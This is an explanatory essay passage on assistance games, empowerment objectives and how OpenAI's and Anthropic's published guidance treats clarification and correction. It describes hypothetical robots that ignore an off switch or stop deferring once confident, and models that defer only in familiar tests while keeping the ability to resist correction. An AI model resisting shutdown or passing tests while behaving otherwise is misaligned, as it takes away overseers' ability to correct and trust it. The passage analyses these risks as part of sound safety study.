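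Empowerment works best when a person will do the rest herself. If Anna comes home tired and wants dinner, a robot that lays out the ingredients for both fish and curry has kept her options open but hasn't fed her. Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as different, and Anna would rather not have some of the new options. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell says a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, because people don't want to lose their abilities. An empowerment measure that looks only a few steps ahead would miss that loss.

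Empowerment is also a fixed objective. A robot that pursues it has some reason to keep its off switch working, since the switch is one way Anna can affect what happens. But if she would have fewer options without the robot, it also has a reason to ignore her when she uses the switch.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking a question. A model should usually attempt an unclear task and tell the user what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to look for the aims and unstated standards behind a request, without reading it too literally or too freely, and to ask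 when the request is genuinely ambiguous. This guidance is similar to how a robot in an assistance game decides whether to ask Anna about yellow paint.

OpenAI and Anthropic treat correction differently from unclear requests. OpenAI tells its models not to adopt goals of their own, including self-preservation and avoiding shutdown. This rule applies however sure the model is of what the user wants. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may object or decline to take part in something, but may not resist by lying or sabotage. Anthropic's main reason is that imperfect training may have given the model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing.

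Anthropic's reason involves uncertainty about the model's values, not about the user's preferences. Carey's faulty robot had the same problem, since it was sure of a reward function with the wrong sign. Anthropic also wants Claude to accept oversight even if it becomes convinced that the argument for doing so is wrong. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a machine that has learned enough stops deferring. The companies' approach is closer to Nayebi's, which ranks deference above the task, although neither company can set a language model's priorities as exactly as his weights do.

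### Goals that come out of training

Neither a published document nor the design of an assistance game determines what a model will do. Developers train a network until it scores well on their examples, but many different networks would behave the same way on those examples. One might keep track of several things Anna could want, while another might have learned to ask a question whenever a request is short. The two could act quite differently in a new situation. Critics who expect advanced AI to come from training ever larger networks therefore think assistance games leave out the hardest part, which is getting the trained network to reason in the intended way.

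Russell told 80,000 Hours about a similar difficulty. He said that agents trained with common kinds of reinforcement learning have no representation of their objective. The reward shapes them from outside, so they can't consider whether the objective is wrong. Language models can write about having the wrong objective, but that doesn't show that such doubts affect what they do.

Supporters can reply that assistance games still usefully describe how a system should behave once people are using it. Developers can then train for that behaviour and test whether they have achieved it. The Minecraft assistant also has a separate output that estimates the goal, which developers can compare with the real house. But nothing guarantees that the policy output, which chooses the actions, relies on that estimate.

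The reply is more convincing about asking clarifying questions than about accepting shutdown. People often make unclear requests, so developers can check thousands of cases to see whether a model asks when it should. They have far fewer realistic cases in which a very capable model could prevent its own correction, and a model that had learned to defer only in familiar situations would pass the ordinary tests.
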